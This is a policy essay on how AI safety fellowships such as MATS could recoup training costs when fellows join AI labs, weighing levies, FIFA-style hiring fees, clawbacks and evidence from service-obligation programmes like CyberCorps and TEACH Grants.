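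If the levy counted only wages, a lab could reduce what it owed by using contractors, moving staff abroad, or paying people in shares. Payroll is also an odd measure of what a lab owes for other people's training. In Stevens's analysis, a levy on wages works like a loan to workers, who receive subsidised training and pay for it out of their wages over time. This helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to train, but it doesn't correct the poaching problem. A tax on profits would correct it, because it draws on the gains employers make when they pay workers less than their work is worth.

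Her reasoning only partly fits AI safety. She assumes that all the employees whose wages are taxed benefit equally from the training, but a lab's accountants and salespeople would get nothing from a safety fellowship. A payroll levy on labs would therefore move money from the companies, and perhaps their staff, to outside trainees. A profits levy might raise nothing from a lab that is spending heavily to grow, because it may report no profit. Revenue is harder to hide. If five companies each had revenue of only $500 million, the threshold for the RAISE Act's main duties, a 1% levy on it would raise $25 million a year, enough to replace all the cash gifts to MATS in 2025. Google's revenue is hundreds of times that threshold, so the rate needed could be tiny.

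A levy-grant scheme also refunds companies that train. Between 1964 and 1982, Britain had Industrial Training Boards for 28 industries. Each board had the legal power to collect a levy from firms in its industry, and paid grants to those it judged to be training their workers properly. France has had a related rule since 1971, which requires employers to spend a set share of payroll on training. The share had reached 1.5% when Stevens wrote, and the system caused little political controversy. Australia tried a very similar rule but suspended it in 1994, after four years of strong opposition from employers' organisations.

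For AI safety, a board could collect a levy from every lab and pay grants to those that ran fellowships or gave money to outside ones. Only a lab that did neither would bear the full levy. Labs could avoid paying by relabelling ordinary staff training as safety training. Even honest claims could empty the fund, because a lab like Anthropic might recover its whole levy for a fellowship it already runs. That refund would be deadweight, money spent on something that would have happened anyway. To support independent training, the board would have to refund only payments to programmes that the labs don't control.

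Politicians have become willing to propose taxes on AI companies, but mostly to deal with unemployment. Representative Greg Casar sponsored a House bill that would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the units of text that models process, and spend the money on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Anthropic's tax proposal in June was also meant to help people who lose work to AI.

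Senator Mark Kelly's proposed "AI Horizon Fund" is closer to a training levy. Large companies that develop or use AI would pay taxes towards union apprenticeships, support for displaced workers, and energy and water systems, according to the Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to The Next Web (2026). The shares would form a public fund. Its annual payouts would fund direct payments to Americans and needs such as health care, education and housing, according to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

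Eyal and Arbel (2025) argue in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* that tax policy could become a powerful tool for making AI safer, given how little companies invest in safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes sending public money to the companies through tax incentives for research on AI security and governance (*AI Security Tax Incentives Memo*, 2025). To qualify, a developer would need, among other things, a public policy on scaling up its models responsibly.

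No bill in Congress appears to impose a levy on labs to fund the training of safety researchers. A supporter could still design one mostly from existing law and proposals, using New York's definition of who pays, the House bill's tax on revenue, and Kelly's use of the money for training. It is unclear whether such a levy could pass. A state levy is uncertain because, as Wiley Rein notes, the Trump administration wants federal AI legislation instead of separate state laws.

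### A fee for each hire: the football precedent

Under a hiring fee, the programme would invoice a lab that hired one of its fellows, perhaps within two years of the fellowship, and spend the money on training someone else. Each lab would pay only for the fellows it hired.

International football has the most developed system of this kind. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, requires clubs that sign players to pay the clubs that trained them, through two charges.

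Training compensation is due when a player signs his first professional contract with a club in another country, and on later international transfers until the end of the season in which he turns 23. FIFA bases the amount on what the new club would have spent to train the player itself. FIFA's *Circular no. 1853* (2023) sets this cost at €90,000 a year for the top category of European clubs and €10,000 for the lowest. The same amounts applied in 2025, according to Sportaran's *Training compensation for Armenian clubs in 2025*. Seasons before the one in which the player turns 16 count at the lowest rate, and FIFA calculates compensation differently for moves within the European Union.

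If a Brazilian club trains a player for three seasons, starting with the season in which he turns 16, and he signs his first professional contract with a top-category European club, that club owes the Brazilian club 3 × €90,000, or €270,000. A third-category European club, for which the training cost is €30,000 a year, would owe €90,000. Clubs in the lowest category owe no training compensation. The Brazilian club's own costs don't affect the amount, although FIFA puts them at no more than $50,000 a year even for the top category in South America.

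The solidarity contribution is a share of the transfer fee, which one club pays another to release a player from his contract. When a player moves to another country before his contract ends, the buying club sets aside 5% of the fee for the clubs that trained him. They receive 0.25% of the fee for each of the four seasons starting with the one in which he turned 12, and 0.5% for each of the next eight. On a €10 million transfer, the Brazilian club would receive €150,000 for its three seasons. Unlike training compensation, the contribution has no age limit, so a club can earn from a player's transfers throughout his career.

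For many years the money was hard to collect. In November 2022 FIFA opened a clearing house in Paris, which uses a player's registration history to identify the clubs that trained him. The FIFA Clearing House Regulations (2025) require the new club to pay the clearing house, which then pays the training clubs. FIFA (2025) reported that the sums distributed were more than triple those distributed before the clearing house existed. The clearing house's first payment, of €159,990, went to SC Malesherbois, a French amateur club, and was well above the club's annual budget, according to FIFA's *Implement transfer system reform and address other governance-related matters* (2026).

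FIFA (2026) reports that transfers of almost 11,000 players had generated $989 million in training rewards by July 2026, or about $90,000 per player. The clearing house had paid out $639 million of this, so more than a third had yet to reach the clubs that earned it, even with a central collector and the power to punish clubs.

FIFA can run this system because a professional needs a registration to play, and a club that defies the rules risks losing access to the sport. AI researchers need no such registration, so a fellowship could charge a hiring fee only if the labs agreed to it or a government required it. No programme seems to have publicly asked a lab to pay for hiring its trainees. MATS could require labs to sign an agreement to pay a fee before they recruit at its events or supply mentors, but it needs those mentors at least as much as the labs need another place to recruit.

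A lab that had signed could avoid the fee by waiting until the two years were over, hiring the fellow as a contractor, or buying the startup that employed them. It could also choose equally good candidates who came without a fee. The solidarity contribution is also hard to apply because labs don't pay transfer fees for researchers. The nearest equivalent would be 5% of first-year salary. On the $350,000 to $500,000 that Anthropic advertises for its residency, that would raise $17,500 to $25,000, slightly less than the direct cost of a summer fellow.

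Football's record-keeping and division of payments are the parts of its system that would carry over best. With a shared record of which programmes each fellow attended and for how long, programmes that trained the same fellow could split one fee by weeks of training, much as FIFA splits the solidarity contribution by season.

FIFA's rules also rest on agreement between the parties. Under new transfer regulations that take effect on 1 January 2027, following a ruling by the EU's top court, clubs, leagues and the players' union must all consent to changes in the employment rules, according to FIFA's *Bureau of the Council approves new regulatory framework* (2026). Players earning less than €150,000 a year will generally receive 5% of the fixed fee for their own international transfer, as *FIFA's 2027 RSTP Reform* explains. Football will thus pay the person who leaves, which is the opposite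 of Bhagwati's approach.

### Pricing a hire

Recruitment agencies often charge around 20% of a recruit's first-year salary, and a fellowship might reasonably ask for the same. The fee would be $70,000 to $100,000 on Anthropic's advertised residency pay, or 2.6 to 3.7 times the $27,000 in stipend and computing that MATS provided for each summer 2026 fellow. A junior recruit might earn less, but the fee would cover the $27,000 on any salary above $135,000.

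Whether the fee covers the full cost depends on which estimate the funder uses.

| Cost per fellow | Salary at which a 20% fee covers it | $70,000 fee as a multiple of cost | $100,000 fee as a multiple of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stipend and computing: $27,000 | $135,000 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Kidd's cost of one more fellow: $40,800 | $204,000 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2025 gifts per fellow: about $100,000 | $500,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

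FIFA's method gives a similar answer. It would charge a lab what the lab would have spent training the person itself. Based on Anthropic's own fellowship, that would be about $88,000 for twelve weeks at current rates.

These sums are large for each fellow but modest for the field. If labs had paid $70,000 for each of the 30 or so people Clay counted working outside the safety teams at labs, the total would have been $2.1 million, about a tenth of the gifts MATS received for 2025 alone. If the fee also covered safety hires, and 50 of the roughly 200 fellows MATS supports in a year joined labs, MATS would collect $3.5 million. It would still need donors for most of its budget, so a levy is better for anyone who wants the industry to pay for the whole field.

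A hiring fee would also reward MATS for sending people to labs. It would receive $70,000 when a fellow joined a capabilities team, but nothing when one joined a university. A programme short of money might start to favour applicants whom labs were likely to hire. Paying the fees into a common fund would weaken that incentive, though it would also give the programme that trained the fellow less reason to chase unpaid invoices.

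The fee would be reasonable compared with what labs already spend. Anthropic's fellowship costs about $125,000 per person, and somewhat more than a third of its fellows join the company, so it spends roughly $350,000 on fellows for each one it recruits. Some of that pays for research rather than recruitment, but a trained MATS fellow for $70,000 would still look cheap. A lab that resented the fee could instead expand its own fellowship and keep its mentors there.

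## The case for funding training without conditions

Many people who run and fund AI safety fellowships reject the premise behind clawbacks and hiring fees, that a fellow's move to a lab is a cost someone should repay. In their view, if donors paid to make advanced AI safer, and a former fellow now does that at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the donors got what they paid for.

### Lab jobs as the intended result

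MATS gave several reasons for this view in 2024. It wanted lab safety teams to be larger, and thought a stronger pool of applicants would lead labs to hire more people. It also wanted those teams to have more research experience and care more about reducing risk, and believed its fellows would help with both. MATS even preferred capabilities researchers who cared about safety to those who didn't, though it conceded that it had also made the ones it had trained better at research.

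A Google DeepMind researcher added that whoever builds human-level AI needs an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to frontier models. The researcher admitted to an obvious bias, and agreed that sending people to capabilities teams would be bad. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that people do excellent work on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) with freely available models that lag behind the best, but he thought access to frontier models mattered more for studying whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one.

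Some funders' staff have made the same move. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He argued that labs can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how to test for danger or sharing evidence of it from their own models. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world but was less sure than he would like to be. He also thought a person could do good at a company that was harmful overall.

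Others support lab jobs more cautiously. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warns that some lab roles might be extremely harmful and advises people to be willing to leave. One commenter, citing data on MATS alumni, said that 27% of them were at AI companies. The commenter was nervous even about safety work there, but guessed that it was worthwhile on balance.

### The case that lab safety work backfires

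Critics argue that safety researchers help labs move faster. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Company leaders and officials understand some safety problems well enough to hold back a system until those problems appear solved, but they may not notice more obscure ones. Solving an obvious problem therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to deal with the obscure ones. Dai developed the argument while trying to understand why Carlsmith's move to Anthropic felt like bad news.

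The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it made chatbots far more useful. Kidd even says that "all safety work is capabilities work", though he thinks someone else would soon have developed this technique. Dai also describes a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may need to practise on today's obvious problems before they can solve harder ones.

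Dai's argument depends more on what researchers study than on who employs them. A university researcher who solved an obvious problem and published the answer would also remove a reason to wait, while a lab employee working on an obscure problem would not. If Dai is right, funders should change what fellows study, because requiring them to work outside the labs would achieve much less.

The worry about silencing critics does depend on the employer. Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined: he needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wished. A new fellow without a public reputation probably could not negotiate such terms. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*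 also asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company, since he could lose a lot of money if his work suggested that a model was unsafe.

These pressures matter more if one company employs much of the field. *Have we already lost* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now takes most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, but gives no count. The essay treats this as reasonable if the best plan is for Anthropic to stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety, and as a serious problem if Anthropic is wrong about key questions or can't make good use of more people. One commenter thought the essay exaggerated, given how many other safety organisations exist. Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite accepting that the concentration of talent there was a real concern.

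Supporters and critics of lab placements have so far relied mostly on judgement. To show that placements succeed, supporters would need cases in which a safety team changed or delayed a release, and some reason to think the lab would not have hired someone equally good without the fellowship. Critics would need to show that a lab released a model sooner because its safety staff had solved a problem, or that researchers who join labs then criticise labs less than similar people outside do. This last claim would be the easiest to check, because many of these researchers write in public.

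### What would have happened without the fellowship

Even when a fellow takes a harmful job, the fellowship is responsible only if it led the fellow there. Suppose 20 fellows join lab safety teams. Without the fellowship, 12 would have joined a lab a year later, six would have stayed in ordinary software jobs, and two would have become independent researchers. The fellowship has therefore drawn two people away from independent research, and a funder that billed for all 20 would overstate that loss tenfold.

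Kidd thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would struggle to grow even when they had money. In his view, then, the programme mostly saves time and helps people find each other. Some alumni credit it with more. In MATS's summer 2026 announcement, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. A fellow quoted in *Alumni outcomes*, a page of testimonials from ERA, another AI safety fellowship, also reports a big counterfactual impact.

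Programmes choose which testimonials to publish, and alumni can only guess what they would have done otherwise. A better test would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS admits about 7% of those who complete an application to a mentor, so it must turn away many who are nearly as good as those it accepts. If the near misses ended up in the same jobs as the fellows a year later, the fellowship would have changed little.

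Evidence that fellows would have joined labs anyway would weaken the case for recoupment, but it would also weaken the case for funding the training at all. Donors can't consistently argue that nothing is owed for this reason and also claim that the fellowship transformed the fellows' careers. They can consistently say that it transforms a few careers and speeds up the rest, but then an equal charge for every fellow would be hard to justify.

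Labs also provide mentors, including for trainees they don't go on to hire. MATS's figures for its winter 2023–24 cohort imply that about a third of the fellows had a mentor at a lab. Some of those fellows presumably went to work for charities or government institutes, which gained researchers trained partly at a lab's expense.

Careers also change for good reasons. A fellow may find that a project has failed, or that a lab is the only place to test an idea. The field's needs also change faster than a contract can. Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes, argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage was now of generalists, such as managers and founders, rather than researchers. An agreement from 2024 that counted only research as a qualifying job would have penalised fellows who moved into those roles.

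### Could a penalty weaken the sense of mission?

People who enter AI safety because they worry about AI's risks may feel they owe something to the donors who funded their training. A clawback could replace that feeling with a financial obligation. Economists call this crowding out, and the best-known example comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, late collection became more common at those centres and remained so after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they kept staff waiting, then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a modest charge and decided it was worth paying.

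A contract that set the price at $20,250 could do the same to a fellow who now feels vaguely that joining a capabilities team would betray the donors. But the parents faced a small charge each time they were late, while a fellow would face one large charge for a decision that might shape a career. The parents also had to see the staff they had kept waiting, whereas a fellow may never meet a donor.

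Later studies have not consistently found the effect. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) tested it with a survey and found very little sign that fines crowded out social motives. Respondents said fines would deter them, and returned to their original answers once the fines were removed. People may behave differently when a real child is waiting, so this weakens the Haifa result but does not overturn it. A French city that fined late parents also saw results contrary to Haifa's. It had involved parents in planning the fine, explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and based the charge on income and the length of the delay. It could also exclude a child as a last resort.

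People may respond differently to penalties. In the experiment reported in *Fee vs Fine*, participants could take money, sometimes at the risk of a penalty. Some took more when a penalty applied, while others stopped taking any. A clawback might likewise deter some fellows from taking lab jobs and free others from guilt about taking them. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk. Mentors gave 85% of fellows at least six out of ten, where five meant someone who might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. A penalty might help keep the other 15%, but it would also apply to the committed majority, who have more motivation to lose. None of the studies involved researchers or career choices, so crowding out is a reason to test a clause on a small group first, but only a weak reason to rule one out.

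### Influencing careers without a contract

A programme could influence where fellows go by choosing them differently. The simplest method is to ask applicants about their plans and favour those who want independent work. But applicants can easily guess which answer will help them get in, and those who answer sincerely may later change their plans.

Choosing different mentors and topics would be harder to game. When MATS surveyed its fellows' career interests in 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. MATS pointed out that 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, areas where labs had leading teams. A critic who worked on AI policy replied that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows, so it could choose more people interested in government. ERA was then planning to put two-thirds of its fellows on governance projects.

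MATS said it lacked policy mentors. It had approached 25 policy researchers for its next two programmes, and seven new people had expressed interest. By January 2026 governance still made up about 10% of MATS's programme, a share that Kidd said had barely changed in two years. He said this was also because the experts who help choose mentors tended to rate governance proposals lower and because other fellowships already specialised in policy. MATS has since added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, according to Kairos. A donor who wanted more policy or theory could pay only for places in those tracks, which would restrict the programme without placing conditions on the fellows.

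Donors could also fund retention grants, which would pay people extra for staying in independent jobs. Kidd guessed that a junior engineer joining a lab's safety team might earn about $350,000. He thought METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, paid more than $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at FAR.AI, another nonprofit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000. Some of the grant money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. The table is based on the assumptions that one recipient in four would otherwise have left and that a grant has to close the whole gap in pay.

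| Independent salary | Gap from a $350,000 lab job | Time for which $100,000 closes the gap | Cost of each extra year of independent work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $300,000 | $50,000 a year | 24 months | $200,000 |
| $170,000 | $180,000 a year | 7 months | $720,000 |
| $100,000 | $250,000 a year | 5 months | $1,000,000 |

Committed researchers will often accept less than a lab would pay, so the true cost may be lower, though lab shares would raise it. A funder could reduce spending on people who wouldn't have joined a lab anyway by paying only those with a lab offer, but that would encourage everyone to get one.

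Suppose the funder instead spent $100,000 a year on checking alumni's jobs and collecting debts. If each fellow owed $20,250, the proportional bill in the earlier example, the funder would break even after five full repayments. If a tenth of 200 fellows moved into capabilities work and half of those paid, it would collect $202,500. After costs, that would fund two and a half more places at Kidd's figure of $40,800. If only a quarter paid, $1,250 would be left.

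A donor who mainly wants to train more people could therefore do better by spending $100,000 on recovery, provided that fellows pay. A retention grant is a more direct way to keep researchers independent, but it is good value only where the employer already pays nearly as much as a lab.

Where no suitable job exists, a donor could fund one. Kidd has sought money for a residency of one to two years, which MATS was considering for senior researchers. At FAR.AI's salaries, $100,000 would pay someone for seven to 12 months, not counting computing and office costs. Funding jobs would help fellows who join labs because they can't find independent work. Neither a clawback nor a bonus for existing jobs would help them.

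### Who would pay if donors did not?

All these alternatives leave donors paying for the original training, including training that labs might otherwise fund. Kidd says that Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling in size each year, and that hiring managers across the field have money but struggle to find good enough people. A rich company with that problem has a strong reason to train its own recruits, as Anthropic already does. If donors keep training recruits for the labs without asking for anything in return, some of their money will pay for training the labs would have funded themselves.

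Supporters can answer that a lab would choose research useful to itself, while donors sustain work on other topics. That argument is strong for places with independent mentors, but weaker for those where a lab employee sets the project and may later hire the fellow. If a third of MATS's roughly 200 fellows a year still have lab mentors, those places cost about $2.7 million at Kidd's figure. Donors could ask the labs to cover that sum without imposing conditions on the fellows. If the labs refused and didn't expand their own programmes either, donors would have some evidence that their money had not been replacing the labs'. MATS has little need to ask the labs for money while it is, in Kidd's words, "well-funded by Coefficient Giving".

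## Whether people under an obligation end up in the intended jobs

A service obligation is worthwhile only if the people who sign it go on to do the intended work. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security without having signed one, so an obligation would have to improve on a high rate. The largest body of evidence comes from medicine, where governments have given people money in return for service for decades, but an American scholarship for cybersecurity students offers the most useful warning.

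### Health workers in underserved areas

*Financial incentives for return of service in underserved areas* (Bärnighausen and Bloom, 2009) reviewed 43 studies of programmes that pay health workers, or students training for those jobs, to serve in areas with too few staff. Thirty-four of the studies covered American programmes, most often the National Health Service Corps, a federal scheme that triples the debt of scholarship recipients who don't serve.

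In pooled results from 25 programmes, an estimated 71% of eligible participants had either completed their service or were doing it at the time of the study (95% confidence interval 60% to 80%). Rates in individual programmes ranged from 33% to 100%. The share who finished was probably lower than 71%, because the estimate leaves out people with a temporary deferral and includes people partway through their service, some of whom may have quit later.

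In medicine, roughly three in ten people who took the money did not serve. MATS reports a better result without any contract. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because moving to a rural clinic is a bigger sacrifice for a doctor than staying in a chosen field is for a researcher, and because MATS's figure includes people at labs. But a funder that counted lab safety jobs as service could not assume that a contract would raise the share of fellows who do safety work.

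Banning buyouts may help, though the evidence is thin. The pooled rate was 84% in programmes where participants could not pay instead of serving, and 67% where they could. Only four of the 25 programmes banned buyouts, and the difference was not statistically significant. A ban may make no difference because people who have decided against serving will leave whatever the terms, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference of 17 percentage points could also be real.

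The timing of the commitment seems to matter more. Bärnighausen and Bloom cite research by Donald Pathman and colleagues on American state programmes, which found that people who committed as students were significantly less likely to serve than those who committed after training, through loan repayment or direct payments. A student who likes family medicine at 22 may prefer a hospital specialty by 28. AI safety fellows have less time to change their minds, since a fellowship lasts months and many fellows already have research or engineering experience. Even so, fellows often join to find out whether the work suits them, and a contract signed on the first day would commit them before they knew. The finding supports paying people after they have started a qualifying job.

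The results on retention depend on what counts as staying. Six of the seven studies of retention at a particular site or area found that people who had come under an obligation were less likely to stay there than colleagues who had come freely. But 11 of 13 studies that looked at underserved areas in general found that participants were more likely to work in one. Many participants apparently left their first post but kept doing the kind of work the programme was meant to support. That pattern would satisfy a donor who cares about the whole field of independent AI safety research, but not a small nonprofit that had spent a year teaching a fellow its methods.

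These comparisons favour the programmes because the researchers counted people as participants only if they had served, which excluded everyone who took the money and then defaulted or bought their way out. Doctors who keep a promise to work in a poor area are likely to be more committed to such areas than those who break it.

People who sign up may also be more likely to work in underserved areas anyway. Suppose 100 students accept scholarships and 71 later serve, but 60 of the 100 would have worked in an underserved area without the money. The programme has then added only 11 doctors. Some studies tried to account for this selection effect by adjusting for whether doctors grew up in an underserved area or had planned to work in one before they enrolled. Two of these studies still found that Corps doctors were more likely than others to serve these areas. Bärnighausen and Bloom treat this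 as the best sign that the programmes change careers, but all 43 studies were observational and none could rule out selection.

It is also unclear whether the programmes increased the total number of health workers in the places that needed them. One model predicted that abolishing the Corps would reduce the supply of physicians in underserved areas by 10% to 11%. Two studies of the same programme in Ontario reached opposite conclusions, and a study from Arizona found no effect. The Corps at least had vacancies to fill. In 2008 it had 4,600 clinicians in service and estimated that the country needed another 27,000. An AI safety nonprofit, by contrast, may have many able applicants for a research post, and if a fellow under an obligation takes it from someone almost as good, the field gains little.

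Evidence from medicine also suggests that matching people to jobs matters. Only 20% of 183 written accounts by people who had served in the Corps were positive, according to one study, while 71% to 90% of participants in the state programmes said they would enrol again. Rural doctors who joined the Corps in the late 1980s complained that they had few acceptable sites to choose from. AI safety fellows could face the same problem if only a few organisations work on their topic.

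The medical evidence is at best a rough guide to how researchers would behave. Bärnighausen and Bloom left out programmes that pay people to take research posts, because they thought medical researchers and clinicians have very different motives.

### Truck drivers who owe for their training

A study of truck drivers by the economists Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks, *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (2017), comes closer to isolating the effect of a contract. It uses records from a large American trucking company that trained its own recruits. The company introduced a stay-or-pay clause, under which drivers owed money if they left within 12 months. It later switched to an 18-month contract under which the debt shrank as the driver worked. Hoffman and Burks could therefore compare drivers who did the same job for the same company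 under different terms.

Both contracts reduced quitting after training, particularly among drivers near the end of the term. This timing suggests the penalty itself changed behaviour, since the effect would have no obvious reason to grow towards the end if the contracts had merely attracted more loyal drivers. The company made more profit from training, but in Hoffman and Burks's model, drivers were worse off than they would have been with no contract.

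This is good evidence that a financial penalty can delay a departure, but the drivers already had the job the company wanted them to keep, whereas an AI safety fellow would still have to find a suitable one. The drivers' debt of a few thousand dollars was also large compared with what they could gain by switching to another trucking company. A clawback would be small compared with the raise a fellow would get by leaving a nonprofit for a frontier lab.

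### CyberCorps before the hiring freeze

CyberCorps is a better match, because it binds people whose computing skills private companies also want. This US government programme pays cybersecurity students' tuition and a stipend for up to three years, and they agree to work in government for as long as the scholarship lasted. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme, and its *CyberCorps® Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) sets out the terms. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) approves each job. Graduates must start work within 18 months and finish their service within five years, or repay the scholarship. Any unpaid sum becomes a federal student loan, with interest counted from the date of the award.

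The government also makes it easier for scholars to serve. Federal agencies can hire them without the usual open competition, and internships let agencies start security checks early. In January 2025, 946 students attended a job fair where 72 agencies had booths.

By October 2025, 5,341 people had graduated, and NSF reported a placement rate of 95.3%. The largest employer was the National Security Agency, which had hired 846 of them. Only 170 graduates were in repayment. This record is much better than the medical programmes', even though companies were competing for the same skills. Selection explains part of the difference. Some students interviewed for CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* had always wanted government work, though others had seen the scholarship mainly as a way to pay for their education.

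The 95.3% is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out graduates who are still looking for work within their 18 months. Graduates count as successes as soon as they find a job, but as failures only if the deadline passes without one. The totals in the appendix to NSF's report allow a fuller calculation.

| People included | Placed | Total | Share placed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduates counted in the official rate | 4,724 | 4,959 | 95.3% |
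| The above, plus graduates still looking | 4,724 | 5,369 | 88.0% |
| The above, plus people who left without graduating | 4,724 | 5,525 | 85.5% |

The number of graduates still looking for jobs, 410, equals the average yearly intake between 2019 and 2024. Of the earlier graduates who found jobs, more than 80% found them within six months, and the average wait was roughly four and a half months. If about 400 people graduate each year and wait that long, around 150 should be looking at any one time, but by October 2025 there were nearly three times as many.

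A breakdown by year of entry would show more clearly which students had trouble finding jobs, but NSF's is unreliable. For people who enrolled in 2021, it gives a placement rate of 96% but lists 155 as placed and 86 as still looking, which makes the rate among graduates about 64%. The yearly rows for placed graduates add up to 4,056, while the stated total is 4,724. The table also shows 320 of the 391 people who enrolled in 2022 still studying in October 2025, although the scholarship lasts three years at most. The recent rows are probably out of date, so the totals are the safer guide.

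Placement rates also don't measure how many graduates complete their service or stay afterwards. In a 2024 survey of graduates who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, about 26% had left their first position within two years. NSF counted a promotion to a different job at the same agency as leaving, so the survey doesn't show how many left government.

### What happened when the government stopped hiring

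In 2025 the Trump administration froze much federal hiring and cut the workforce. Agencies withdrew job and internship offers to CyberCorps students. The students still owed the service, and CyberScoop reported that many faced debts of more than $100,000 if they could not find a government job in time. More than 200 of them organised to seek a solution.

Students have always had to find their own jobs, and Texas A&M University's *CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service* page still states that each student is responsible for "identifying, applying for, and securing a qualified position". This was a minor risk while agencies were hiring. During the freeze, an official email told students to "get creative" in their search. A student said that at one job fair in September 2025, some agencies had no vacancies, and most of the jobs on offer elsewhere were not in cybersecurity and would not have counted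 as service. State and local governments, the main alternative, also had few openings.

One student considered a private-sector job, which might have paid enough to clear the loan, but felt guilty about taking one after promising to work for the government. According to the crowding-out argument, the contract should have replaced the student's sense of duty with a financial calculation. It evidently did not, but one student is too few to test the argument.

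OPM announced in November 2025 that it would work with NSF on a "mass deferment", which would give graduates longer to find work once a government shutdown ended. An OPM spokesperson said no scholars had been sent into repayment, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. An organiser of the student group replied that extra time would do little while agencies were not hiring. NSF stopped enrolling new scholars in autumn 2025 and resumed in January 2026.

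The recovery was uneven. In December 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence, offered students and graduates 100 places (MeriTalk, *CISA opens 100 cyber roles for students through CyberCorps program*). By April 2026 it had cancelled that summer's internships because Congress had not funded its parent department. In an email quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, a CISA official apologised for the "run-around" students had received "two years in a row". The deferment was still only a plan that month (CyberScoop, *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*), though an OPM official expected to place nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months.

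NSF has since relaunched the programme as CyberAICorps, which trains students to use AI in cybersecurity and to secure AI systems, and has announced the first awards, to 14 universities. Officials also emailed universities to warn that students already enrolled in the older scheme would not be employable in two or three years without a significant background in AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026). The same email suspended the target of placing about 70% of graduates in federal jobs, because the government could not meet it in the near term.

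DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that CISA was rebuilding its workforce by September 2026 and had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance. Not all of them are scholars, and an offer does little to help someone meet an 18-month deadline until they can start work. NSF's last published placement count dates from October 2025, so it is unclear how many of the 410 graduates have found qualifying jobs.

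The scholars had done what they agreed to do, but the government was both their creditor and almost the only employer that could release them from the debt. Coefficient Giving similarly funds both MATS and many of the AI safety nonprofits where fellows would serve. If it cut its grants, qualifying jobs would disappear just when fellows needed them. A private funder could forgive the debts faster than a government agency can, but the contract would have to require it.

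### Teachers whose grants became loans

Obligations can also fail even when the jobs exist and people are doing them. The US government's TEACH Grants give trainee teachers up to $4,000 a year. In return, recipients must spend four of the eight years after finishing their course teaching a subject that is short of teachers in a school serving low-income families. If they don't, the grant becomes a loan, with interest charged from the date of each grant payment.

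A 2018 American Institutes for Research study of the programme for the Department of Education found that 63% of recipients who had begun their service period before July 2014 had their grants converted to loans. Some had left teaching or never started. Others taught in a school or subject that didn't qualify, or had trouble with the annual form proving that they were serving. Teachers who were doing the required teaching could lose the grant because their paperwork was late or incomplete. The department later restored many of these grants and stopped converting them merely because a teacher had missed an annual form.

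The 63% combines people who changed careers with people who misunderstood the rules and people whom the administrators failed, so it doesn't measure how many broke their promise. An AI safety funder that copied NIH's yearly form could have the same problem on a smaller scale, because fellows change jobs often, work abroad, and sometimes do research on a grant without any supervisor. If a fellow misses a form, the funder should call them, and the debt should fall due only after the funder has established that the fellow is not doing qualifying work.

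TEACH Grants also show the danger of defining jobs narrowly. A teacher may accept a post in good faith and be reassigned to another subject the next year. Similarly, an AI safety researcher's nonprofit might move from interpretability to policy. Few donors would see that as a betrayal, but it might breach a contract that specified "technical research".

### How many qualifying jobs there could be

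A funder that required fellows to work outside the labs would need enough jobs there to absorb them. No public count of such vacancies seems to exist, but a rough model can give an estimate. Suppose independent organisations expand their staff by 25% a year and replace another 10% who leave, so that they hire 35 people a year for every 100 they employ. If half of these posts suit a newly trained researcher, and people who never did a fellowship take half of those, about nine posts a year are left for former fellows.

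| People employed in independent AI safety work | Hires per year | Posts suited to new researchers | Posts filled by fellows |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 175 | 88 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 350 | 175 | 88 |
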